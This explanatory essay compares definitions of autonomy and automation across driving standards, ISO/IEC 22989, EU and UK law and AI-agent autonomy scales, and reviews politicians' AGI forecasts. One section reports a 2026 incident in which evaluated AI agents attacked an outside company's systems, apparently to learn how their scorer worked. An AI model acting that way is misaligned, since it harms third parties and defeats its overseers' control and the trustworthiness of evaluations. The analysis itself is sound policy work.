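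The definition of AGI doesn't mention autonomy. A system could do nearly everything that people do and still take every goal from its operators, which would make it general but heteronomous. The OpenAI Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, which refers to "highly autonomous systems". Under the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy, these would be machines that can change their own goals, but OpenAI surely means only that they work without much help.

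These definitions have not changed since 2022, and that year's ISO/IEC edition was still in force in June 2026, with two amendments in preparation. Voting on the draft of the first, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1*, closed in November 2025. The abstract of the German version, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) from DIN, Germany's standards body, describes added terms relating to generative AI but mentions no change to autonomy or AGI. The planned publication date in Europe is March 2027. Work on the second amendment began in October 2025, but DIN's entry doesn't give its subject.

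### Levels of driving automation

The terms "Level 3" and "Level 4" for cars come from a scale published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The current version is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021). ISO publishes the same content as PAS 22736, whose foreword calls the two documents "technically equivalent" (ISO/SAE International, 2021). They describe driving systems and set no requirements for them, but one of their stated purposes is to help settle the scope of laws.

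J3016 divides up the "dynamic driving task", which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it. Choosing the destination is not part of this task, so a person can hand all of it to the car and still decide where to go.

| Level | Name | Who drives and watches the road | Who takes over on failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
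| 1 | Driver Assistance | Driver; the system either steers or controls speed | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | Unlimited |

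The limits in the last column make up the operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. They can include types of road, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. The motorway pilot's domain might be motorways in dry weather below 95 km/h, and the taxi's might be the streets inside a ring road. Level 5 has no such limits, but the car only has to handle conditions that a typically skilled human driver could, so it may stop at a flooded road that would stop a person too.

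Levels 3 and 4 differ in who takes over when something fails. SAE and ISO clarified the distinction in 2021 because they considered it confusing, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). If the sensors fail on the motorway, a Level 3 car asks the person in the driver's seat to take over, and NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator, tells that person "you must be available". If the person has fallen asleep, the car may be able to stop in its lane as a last resort, but the design relies on someone responding. Level 4 designs don't rely on a person to respond. J3016 includes a scenario in which a Level 4 vehicle suffers a complete power failure and still brings itself to what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, for example by pulling over and stopping.

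The revision also added terms for remote support. A control-room worker who tells a stuck taxi that it may drive around a fallen tree is assisting it, and the taxi remains at Level 4. But a worker who steers the taxi around the tree over a video link is driving it.

SAE International's levels apply to the feature that is switched on, so the same car can be at Level 3 on the motorway and Level 1 in town. The levels also depend on what the design expects of people, so someone who neglects the road to watch a film while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver.

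The levels describe how work is divided between person and machine, and most of them indicate little about how hard the work is, so a higher level doesn't mean a more capable machine. A shuttle that circles one car park at walking pace can be at Level 4, while a car that handles dense motorway traffic is at Level 3 because it may need its driver to take over. The same applies to AI agents, for which researchers have adapted the scale, as *Defining AI Agents* recounts. Doing a trivial job without help shows only that an agent can do that job.

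ISO still listed the first edition of PAS 22736, from 2021, as current in July 2026.

### Why SAE gave up the word "autonomous"

J3016 lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, along with "self-driving", "unmanned" and "robotic". Roboticists originally used the word for systems that can make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but it gradually became a synonym for "automated". That usage hides whether a car relies on outside information or cooperation, which would make it "cooperative" in J3016's terms. Some people reserve "autonomous" for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American states use it from about Level 3. In law, autonomy means self-government, and J3016 notes that even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users.

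The point about algorithms would also rule out a machine that rewrote its own goals, since that machine would run on algorithms too. Obedience is the better reason not to call the taxi autonomous. The taxi goes where people send it, so it isn't autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition either. SAE drops the word altogether, while ISO and IEC reserve it for something stronger than full automation.

In *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, written at the European Commission's research centre, Fernández Llorca (2021) complained that people use "autonomous", "automated", "driverless" and several other terms interchangeably. ISO hasn't settled on one usage either. Its standard for earth-moving machinery (ISO, 2025) defines "levels of automation and autonomy" without reserving "autonomy" for systems beyond full automation. The UN's International Maritime Organization uses "autonomous"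 more loosely still. It defines a "Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship" as a ship with decision support systems that can operate independently of people "to various degrees".

### The shifting meaning of "highly automated"

The meaning of "highly automated" has varied nearly as much, although the term seems safer because it doesn't imply self-government. In SAE's scheme, high automation is Level 4, which includes the taxi but not the motorway pilot, because the pilot may need its driver to take over.

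In Germany it is the other way round. Before SAE published its levels in 2014, a working group at the Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), led by Tom Gasser, drew up a scale for a report on the legal consequences of automation. On that scale, a *hochautomatisiert* (highly automated) system controls steering and speed for a time in specific situations. The driver doesn't have to monitor it constantly but must take over when asked, and is given enough time to do so. Such a system, for example a motorway pilot, is at SAE's Level 3. A *vollautomatisiert* (fully automated) system, the next step on the German scale, can bring the car to a safe state if the driver doesn't respond, which is close to SAE's Level 4. J3016 lists the English version of the report among its references, so SAE knew its terms didn't match the German ones.

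American officials used "highly automated" more broadly. In its federal policy of September 2016, NHTSA applied "highly automated vehicle" to everything from Level 3 to Level 5. A year later it switched to SAE's "automated driving system", which covers the same three levels. A German engineer who heard an American regulator promise rules for highly automated vehicles in 2016 could have pictured a car with an attentive owner, while the regulator also meant cars without a steering wheel.

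In shipping, "highly automated" has an even broader meaning. In the introduction to its vocabulary for ships, ISO (2022) refers to "highly automated ships, including fully uncrewed and/or autonomous ships", which makes an autonomous ship a kind of highly automated one. ISO/IEC 22989 separates the two, with high automation at level 4 and autonomy at level 6. Readers who see "highly automated" in a policy document therefore have to find out which scale it uses, and they can't check the document if it doesn't name one.

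### Autonomy with goals from people

Many engineers will call a machine autonomous even if people choose its goals. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did so in ALFUS, its framework of autonomy levels for unmanned systems such as drones and ground robots. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, quotes the NIST definition of autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned by its human operator(s)", or by another system. NIST grades this ability by how complex the mission is, how difficult the environment is and how little help the system needs from people. Because the difficulty of the job counts, the car-park shuttle and the motorway car would get very different grades.

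The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces definitions of two modes of operation for unmanned systems. A semi-autonomous system works alone between interactions with people. A fully autonomous one accomplishes "its assigned mission, within a defined scope" and adapts to conditions without human intervention. People therefore still choose the mission and its limits, whereas under the ISO/IEC definition they would not.

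acatech, the German National Academy of Science and Engineering, reached a similar view in 2017. Its expert forum on autonomous systems called a system autonomous only if it can "achieve a predetermined goal independently and adapted to the situation", and it has to do so without human control or detailed programming. This excludes the dishwasher, which works alone but follows a program that somebody wrote out step by step. It includes a taxi that learned to handle traffic from examples.

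bidt objects to the ISO/IEC wording on these grounds. If an autonomous system decides which goal to pursue as well as how to pursue it, what does its "own" goal have to do with the reasons why people built it? A taxi company wants a machine that gets passengers to the airport. It has no use for one that may lose interest in airports. The glossary adds that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others, which explicitly treat goals as predetermined.

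The objection is fair as a complaint about usage, since hardly anybody who buys an "autonomous" tractor expects it to change its own purpose. It is weaker as a criticism of the concept, because a standard can name a property that nobody wants, and regulators may need a word for systems that have it.

More seriously, the ISO/IEC definition doesn't explain what counts as changing a goal. Suppose a passenger asks for the airport, but the airport closes and the taxi drives to the railway station instead. The taxi has changed its goal if the goal was to reach the airport, but only its route if the goal was to help the passenger leave town. The answer depends on how somebody described the goal beforehand, and two inspectors could describe it differently.

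### Adler's distinction

Rasmus Adler is a safety engineer who manages the autonomous-systems programme at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. In the institute's *Autonomous or merely highly automated* (2019), he says he thinks a vehicle that takes over certain driving tasks is, strictly speaking, automated or at best highly automated, even if people call it autonomous.

He classifies systems mainly by how well people understand them. A system is automated, however complicated, if engineers are sure how it will behave in a given situation, and autonomous if they are not. The uncertainty typically comes from machine learning, where developers give the system examples or rewards instead of writing out what it should do.

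The other criterion is responsibility. An autonomous system works without anybody having to monitor it, because nobody can be responsible for each thing it does. Adler concludes that its makers have to build it to be dependable enough to run unsupervised, not that the machine becomes morally responsible.

The two criteria conflict, since an unpredictable machine seems to be the last one that people should leave unsupervised. Adler proposes adding a second, simpler system. The learned software proposes a manoeuvre, and a monitor that engineers fully understand blocks it if it falls outside a safe range. The monitor is automated, but the vehicle as a whole remains autonomous because its behaviour within those limits is still unpredictable. Adler is also less strict than SAE about outside help. In his view, a car that uses data from other vehicles can still be autonomous, and he calls it an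 "open" autonomous system.

Under the understanding criterion, the taxi would stop being autonomous if engineers worked out exactly how its software makes decisions, even though the taxi itself hadn't changed. A passenger and the taxi's designer could also disagree about whether it is autonomous, and both could be right. The criterion is therefore unsatisfying as a description of machines, but it is a rather good guide to what a safety inspector should ask for. Inspectors can check an automated system by tracing its behaviour in detail, but they can't do that with a system whose makers don't fully understand its behaviour.

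Other scales also treat predictability as part of autonomy. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* proposes six levels, from a deterministic system, which always gives the same output for the same input, to one that can modify or copy itself. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Autonomy*, a scale for research technology, starts with a script whose outcome the operator fully knows. It labels that script "manual", although ISO/IEC 22989 would call it automated if it runs without human intervention.

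### The two vehicles in every scheme

The table applies each scheme to the motorway pilot and the one-city taxi, assuming that both vehicles use machine learning to interpret camera images and that the taxi can stop safely without help.

| Scheme | Motorway pilot | One-city taxi | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | Level 3, conditional automation | Level 4, high automation | Who takes over on failure |
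| ISO/IEC 22989 | Level 3, heteronomous | Level 4 or 5, heteronomous | How much of the mission it does alone, and whether it can change its goal |
| German highway institute | Highly automated | Fully automated, or beyond the scale | Whether it needs the driver to respond |
| US policy of 2016 | Highly automated | Highly automated | Whether the system watches the road |
| ALFUS and related terms | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous within its scope | Whether people intervene during the mission |
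| acatech | Probably not autonomous | Autonomous | Whether it reaches a given goal without control or detailed programming |
| Adler | Highly automated | Autonomous | Whether people can predict it and have to stand by |

Some of these entries are judgements. The taxi's ISO/IEC level depends on how its owner describes the mission. It reaches level 5 if the mission is to carry passengers within the city, because it does all of that, but stays at level 4 if the mission is to carry them wherever they want to go. By contrast, SAE states the operational design domain separately from the level, so nobody can raise a car's level by describing its mission more narrowly.

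ALFUS doesn't fit the motorway pilot perfectly, because NIST wrote it for machines with no operator on board. "Semi-autonomous" is still the closest term, since the car works alone between its requests to the driver. The pilot could count as autonomous under acatech's definition if its goal were only to drive the next ten kilometres of motorway, but it may need a person even for that. It is unpredictable enough to be autonomous on Adler's test, but fails because someone has to be ready to take over.

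The schemes differ most clearly in how they would classify a self-driving taxi that detects higher fares in the next town and starts working there without human approval. Under ISO/IEC 22989, this shows that the taxi is autonomous, because it changed its own domain of use. SAE would still class it as a Level 4 system, now operating outside its operational design domain. Under ALFUS and acatech's definition, the taxi was already autonomous before the move, and it has now stopped doing the job that people gave it.

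A minister who hears that "autonomous AI" is coming might picture either a taxi that completes its trips without human help or one that leaves the town it was meant to serve. These call for different precautions. Neither taxi has to be AGI, since both could drive without being able to do unrelated tasks such as filling in a tax return.

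## Autonomy in AI law and in AI agents

Lawmakers mostly use "autonomy" in a much weaker sense than the one in the ISO/IEC 22989 standard. An email spam filter is autonomous enough to count as an AI system under the European Union's AI Act, but even a driverless taxi isn't autonomous under the standard, because it can't change its own purpose.

The Act applies to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". They must also infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement".

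The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), first published in February and made final in July, require very little independence and exclude only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system still qualifies when a person supplies every input by hand, as long as nobody specifies the exact output. A spam filter therefore qualifies, because people send the emails but the filter works out which ones are junk. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

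The requirement to infer excludes far more software than the requirement of autonomy. A dishwasher runs by itself but only follows a fixed programme. The Commission also leaves out spreadsheets and programs that predict tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. The definition doesn't measure how capable a system is, so even an excellent chess program can fall outside it if it searches through moves using rules that people wrote.

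The guidelines blur the two requirements at one point. They say that some systems fall outside the definition because of their limited capacity to "adjust autonomously their output", although they also say that an AI system doesn't have to adapt after deployment. A developer would struggle to tell from this how much self-adjustment a system needs to meet the definition.

### The OECD's definition

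The EU's wording closely follows a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In 2023 the OECD dropped the phrase "operate with varying levels" because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time. The AI Act kept the phrase. If it were read that way, the Act would cover a car with a motorway pilot, which passes control between the car and the driver, but perhaps not a spam filter, which always works the same way. The Commission avoids this problem by requiring only that a system have some independence.

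The OECD also dropped from its definition of AI the requirement that people define a system's objectives. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* interpreted this as recognition that AI systems can learn new objectives. If so, the change might look like preparation for machines with their own goals.

The OECD's explanatory memorandum supports a more modest interpretation. It says that a system's objectives "can always be traced back to a human", even when nobody has stated them. For example, software trained on a company's past hiring decisions may learn to favour the kind of applicant the company used to hire, even if nobody wrote that down as a goal. The memorandum acknowledges that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. But it defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can learn or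 act without human involvement after people have delegated the work to it. A system can therefore be autonomous in the OECD's sense while people still decide what it is for.

### Machinery and road vehicles

EU law on machine safety uses "autonomous" for machines that have a human supervisor. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. Its definitions in Article 3 don't include "autonomous mobile machinery", so the meaning has to come from the safety requirements in Annex III. According to CEMA, which represents European makers of agricultural machinery, these requirements provide for a supervisor who receives information and alerts from the machine and can stop or restart it. The trade magazine Mondo Macchina lists this supervisory function among the regulation's new requirements.

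A robot that weeds a field alone while a farmer follows its alerts could be autonomous under the EU regulation, which provides for a supervisor for autonomous machines. Under ISO/IEC 22989, the robot would be heteronomous, meaning subject to outside control, because the standard treats freedom from supervision as part of autonomy.

The regulation doesn't cover ordinary road vehicles, but Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does. Under that Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The one-city taxi from the previous section meets this definition. So does the motorway pilot while its owner reads a book, even though the owner may have to take over later. The Act has "automated" in its title, but its central test uses "self-driving" and "autonomously", which the engineers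 at SAE advise against.

| Text | What autonomy requires | Spam filter | Motorway pilot | One-city taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Some independence from human involvement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OECD memorandum | Learning or acting without people after they delegate the work | To some degree | To some degree | To a greater degree |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The vehicle drives and nobody watches in order to intervene immediately | Not covered | Yes | Yes |
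| ISO/IEC 22989 | Ability to change its own domain of use or goal without outside control | No | No | No |

Any AI system that is autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989 is also autonomous enough for the AI Act, since a system that can change its goals without oversight has at least some independence. But a system can be autonomous enough for the Act without being autonomous under the standard. A company could therefore correctly tell a regulator that its product has some autonomy and tell a customer who follows the standard that it has none. The European Commission cites the standard in its guidelines, but only to argue that the two documents' accounts of inference are compatible, and it doesn't say the same about autonomy.

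### Whether the AI Act assumes AGI

The autonomy condition doesn't rely on near-term AGI. Even if everyone knew AGI was decades away, the EU would still need a definition that covered the software employers and banks use today. Meeting the definition also has few consequences by itself. The Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because most duties depend on what a system is used for, and general-purpose models have a separate chapter.

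The Act could apply to an AGI if somebody built one, because the Commission's scale runs from fully manual systems to ones that operate without any human involvement. A critic could object that the definition therefore has no upper limit, which is similar to Holland Michel's complaint that governments define AI so broadly that their policies extend to systems that may never exist. But a law can cover something without assuming that it will arrive, just as a law against theft covers the theft of gadgets that nobody has invented yet.

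The word "autonomy" in a statute could still mislead an official into thinking that lawmakers believe in self-directing machines, which would fit Salvaggio's worry that believers in AGI supply the language of policy. The legal texts give this worry little support. The Commission's examples of independence include an old kind of software, an expert system that takes a person's input and produces a recommendation.

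Nearly every AI system clears this low bar, so knowing that a system has "autonomy" doesn't tell an inspector how closely people need to watch it. The Commission says providers should consider a system's level of autonomy when they plan human oversight, but its guidelines contain no scale for measuring it.

### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

Such a scale would be most useful for AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a code editor to pursue a goal over many steps. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and the law, calls agents autonomous but says they pursue "defined goals" within "prescribed instructions and guardrails". All of these descriptions give the agent some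 choice about how to do a job, but none includes the ability to choose a different job.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The user can be a person or another AI system. To illustrate the levels, they imagine an agent whose model, tools and task stay the same at every level. The task is to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy.

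| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and agent agree on a plan and divide the work; the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice; the user can request changes but can't take over directly |
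| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it needs something such as a password or approval for an important step |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can only watch or switch it off |

On this account, autonomy is a design decision, so it doesn't automatically increase as models improve. A simple agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision, while a much more capable one may have to ask permission before every step. To predict how many agents will run unsupervised, a government therefore needs to know what developers and their customers will allow, as well as how models score on tests.

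Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability affects that decision. If an agent is nearly always right, checking its work starts to look like a waste of money. An agent's official level can also differ from its level in practice. Feng and colleagues warn that users at level 4 may approve requests without thinking. If a user approves every request, the agent is working at something close to level 5, even if it is documented as level 4.

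Under one proposal, an independent body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, and developers would renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed. To measure the level, testers would first run the agent without any help. If it failed, they would involve a user a little more in each round until it succeeded. The amount of help it needed would determine its level.

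This test partly undermines the separation between autonomy and capability. If a developer put a better model into an agent and changed nothing else, the agent would probably need less help and could move up a level. A certificate based on the test would then reflect the agent's skill as well as its design.

Even a level 5 agent is not autonomous in the ISO/IEC sense, because the user still makes the original request and can switch the agent off.

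*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts these five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) instead uses six levels modelled on driving automation, starting with a fully programmed task. Its level 3 agent can hand control back to a person, whereas a level 3 agent in the scheme by Feng and colleagues consults the user but keeps the lead. A contract for "a level 3 agent" would therefore have to specify which scale it uses.

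Official bodies have also been working on definitions. In February 2026, the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compared existing definitions of AI agents and "agentic AI" and matched their common features to the OECD definition of an AI system. The working paper sets no technical standard, but it treats agents as AI systems with particular features, so a country that uses the OECD definition may not need a new legal category for them. *AI in the Agentic Age*, by France's advisory council on AI (CIANum), similarly describes agentic AI as an evolution of software and infrastructure, not the result of a single breakthrough.

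### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation acted against the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. The incident tests the ISO/IEC definition because nobody had sent the agents there, which raises the question of whether they changed their domain of use or their goal.

The best independent evidence is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. The attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers. These findings are somewhat uncertain because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, lacked data on a small part of the activity, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents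 that were often unreliable.

The case for a change of domain is fairly simple, because OpenAI gave the agents test tasks that did not include another company's systems. The agents' own reasoning identified the attack as out of scope, so this was unlike a taxi crossing a city boundary because its map was wrong. METR's finding about motive can also support the case for a change of goal. Stealing the answers would have been a shortcut to completing the assigned work, but investigating the scorer was a separate project that nobody had requested.

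The same finding can support the opposite conclusion. If the agents' goal was to get a passing score, learning about the scorer was a new way to pursue the same goal, much as the previous section's taxi took a passenger to the railway station because the airport had closed. Arguably, the domain didn't change either, because the standard refers to a system's *intended* domain of use, and OpenAI's intentions were the same after the attack as before it.

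The burglar argument would make part of the definition useless, because if only a system's makers can change its intended domain, no system could ever do so by itself. A better question is whether the agents extended their work to a new domain on their own, and they appear to have done so. The evidence for a new goal is weaker, because the goal of getting a passing score explains both the assigned work and the attack.

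Under the standard, changing domain would make the agents autonomous if it happened without outside control or oversight. It is less clear whether it did, because OpenAI was running the evaluation and could presumably have stopped it, but its control didn't prevent the attack. The standard doesn't specify whether control means the power to switch a system off, in which case the agents were heteronomous throughout, or actually keeping it within its limits, in which case they were autonomous for a time.

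Hugging Face needed protection in either case. The levels Feng and colleagues propose wouldn't have been enough to show the danger, because they measure how much an agent involves its user, not whether it stays within its assignment. A level 5 agent could work alone for a week without leaving its task, while a level 2 agent could cause damage between two conversations with its user. An inspector would need to test separately whether an agent respects its limits.

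### Autonomy without generality

An agent can exceed its limits without being AGI, because autonomy and generality are different properties. The weeding robot can work alone all day and still be unable to write a letter. The taxi that moves to the next town for higher fares is autonomous even in the strict ISO/IEC sense, but it doesn't need general intelligence to do this.

A system can also be general but have very little autonomy. Suppose a company builds a model that matches skilled adults at most cognitive tasks, but allows it to act only when a person approves each step. Morris and colleagues could count it as AGI, because their levels depend on what a system is capable of doing. It would not meet the OpenAI Charter's definition, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". If the model also outperformed people at most economically valuable work, removing the approval step could make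 it AGI under the Charter without making it any more capable.

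## What political leaders have said about the arrival of AGI

*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (von der Leyen, 2025) is one of the critics' main examples. In the speech, given on 20 May 2025, she recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She then said, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Her "we" sounded like an official forecast because she heads the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws and budgets.

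She used the forecast to argue for a more flexible budget. The EU had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020 and allocated 90% of it in advance, and the flexible part was worth less than 4%. AI was her example of a change nobody had planned for, and she then turned to storms, floods and heatwaves. This proposal doesn't rely on near-term AGI, because a more flexible budget would still make sense if AGI were decades away. The speech also announced a European Competitiveness Fund that would invest in AI among other sectors, but she defended the fund as a way to replace a confusing number of programmes with one set of rules.

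Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, delivered in Paris in February 2025, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year, whereas in May she said "we expect".

### The scientists' letter

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaigning organisation, asked the Commission under freedom-of-information rules where the sentence had come from. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied quotations from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI model companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that the models run on.

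On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America. A week later there were more than 200, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). Shrishak is a fellow at the ICCL and signed the letter.

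The letter, which peberanek quotes at length in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, calls the sentence "unscientific and inaccurate". It describes the executives' remarks as marketing, driven by profit and ideology "rather than empirical evidence and formal proof", and warns that repeating them damages Europe's credibility during a speculative bubble. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, the signatories also wanted the Commission to test such claims in future and to have access to independent scientific advice.

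The Commission did not withdraw the sentence in its reply. A spokesperson quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested". The spokesperson added that planning had to stay flexible and prepare for different scenarios. This position is sensible and fits the argument of the speech quite well, but it is weaker than von der Leyen's claim, because she gave a year and said that the Commission expected it.

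Her critics made the sentence stronger than it was. The speech mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, yet the headline of Combs's article describes her as commenting on superintelligence, and Shrishak and Birhane say that she echoed speculation about both. People who welcomed the speech did much the same. *President of European Commission expects human level AI by* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "human level AI" in its title, although it suggests that she was moving towards earlier dates in general and not really making a prediction.

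### The sentence in 2025 and in 2026

Von der Leyen didn't explain what she meant by "approach human reasoning". She might have meant that AI would soon do nearly as well as people on tests of reasoning, or that AGI was close.

The claim about tests had some support in May 2025. Published test results were already rising, although GPT-5, with its large gain in on-the-spot reasoning, did not come out until three months after the speech. An adviser could have cited the published results, but the Commission cited three executives instead.

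The claim about AGI had very little support, even from the heads of AI companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* collects their forecasts from around that time:

| Date | Speaker | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman, OpenAI | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" |
| October 2024 | Amodei, Anthropic | Could arrive as early as 2026, or much later |
| January 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | OpenAI knows how to build AGI; AI agents will soon join the workforce |
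| June 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI "will begin to happen in 2030" |

Three thousand days is more than eight years, so Altman's first forecast allows for a date well after 2026. Amodei gave 2026 as the early end of a wide range. If the Commission had Amodei's forecast in mind, it repeated the early date without "or much later".

Von der Leyen's sentence also gives a reason to doubt the new forecast, because by her own account the expected date had moved about 24 years earlier in roughly five years. The old forecast's failure doesn't show that the new one was good, and somebody who has just seen a forecast miss by that much should probably give the next one as a wide range.

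Von der Leyen's statement was premature as a claim about AGI but defensible as a claim about reasoning tests. The Commission, however, defended it with the wrong evidence, relying on the views of people who sell AI. They may know a great deal about the technology, and they may be right, but the Commission should also have consulted independent experts.

By December 2026 the claim about tests had held up fairly well, since the best models came close to human performance on some demanding reasoning puzzles. The claim about AGI had not, since nobody had shown that even GPT-6 Astra met any but the loosest definition of AGI. The letter's charge of "unscientific" has therefore held up better than its charge of "inaccurate". The later test results don't strengthen the Commission's evidence, because it didn't have them in May 2025.

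The letter also has a weakness, because a profit motive is a good reason to check what Amodei says but doesn't show that he is wrong, and no technology forecast comes with "formal proof". If the Commission had followed the letter's advice about independent evidence, it might still have concluded that AI was improving much faster than it had assumed in 2020.

### How company forecasts reach officials

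*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves of the Open University of Catalonia, uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Ordinary hype surrounds a product and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype can attract money and attention for years because nobody can check its promises in the present. The paper's main case is AGI, which its promoters treat as close enough to require quick investment and light regulation, but too distant for anyone to have to answer for a missed date.

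The paper describes how a company's forecast reaches government in several steps. The promise of AGI has to be vague enough for people with different hopes to support it. Visible progress then makes it credible, as when OpenAI's research suggested that larger models perform better and the success of ChatGPT seemed to confirm this. Company leaders take the promise to legislators through testimony, open letters, manifestos and proposed safety rules. Security institutes turn it into a question of national power, for example by comparing AGI to nuclear technology. The process ends in projects such as the $500 billion Stargate plan.

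One of the paper's examples is a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, where senators heard Altman warn about the dangers of AGI and Gary Marcus say that "we're not that close". The paper adds that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development followed six days later, but it dates the letter to 22 March, almost two months before the hearing. The mistake doesn't affect the argument much, but it undermines the suggestion that the hearing led to the letter.

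A bigger problem is that the paper is theoretical. It says that companies' changing timelines "often reflect funding cycles", but doesn't compare the dates of the forecasts with the dates of the funding. Nor does it trace any forecast to an official's decision. The ICCL's request partly fills this gap by documenting how a forecast passed from three named executives into a speech by the head of the Commission, but it doesn't trace the forecast beyond the speech. Von der Leyen's sentence also fits the theory imperfectly, because it named a year that people could check.

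Karsten Wildberger, Germany's minister for digitalisation, went further than von der Leyen by claiming that machines had already overtaken people. In a speech on Europe's digital sovereignty, he said that "machines surpass humans in what previously made us unique: our intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane object that he gave no evidence and that he endorsed Huang in the same speech. Taken literally, his claim is false under most definitions of AGI in use, including the one based on a well-educated adult. But digital sovereignty means depending less on foreign technology, and a government can want that whether or not machines are more intelligent than people.

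Shrishak and Birhane think such speeches have consequences, and they find the same expectation of AGI in the Commission's AI Continent plan. Their first example of a cost is less convincing. The Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on GPT@EC, its own generative AI project. That may be a waste of money, but the project uses existing kinds of AI, so its merits and faults don't depend on whether AGI arrives.

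Some executives have direct contact with political leaders. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI* reports that von der Leyen spoke to heads of government and technology leaders, including Amodei, at a G7 meeting in Évian in June 2026. American authorities had just forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models on national security grounds, and she asked that European citizens and companies be able to use the best models safely. Europeans' loss of access gave the Commission an ordinary reason to talk to Amodei that day.

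### Washington in 2025

Two months before the budget speech, the New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, under the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Buchanan was less definite than the headline. He said he didn't love the term "A.G.I.", and gave what he called the canonical definition, a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can. He doubted that anyone would quite see such a system within the next four years, but he expected something like it.

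Klein then suggested a different standard, systems that could replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Buchanan agreed, and added that they might replace only key parts of those jobs. In about a minute, the standard had moved from doing nearly everything a person can do to doing parts of a job such as an accountant's. The last standard is by far the easiest to meet, and a listener could easily have mistaken Buchanan's confidence about it for confidence about the first. Salvaggio was right to pick this interview as an example of a shifting definition.

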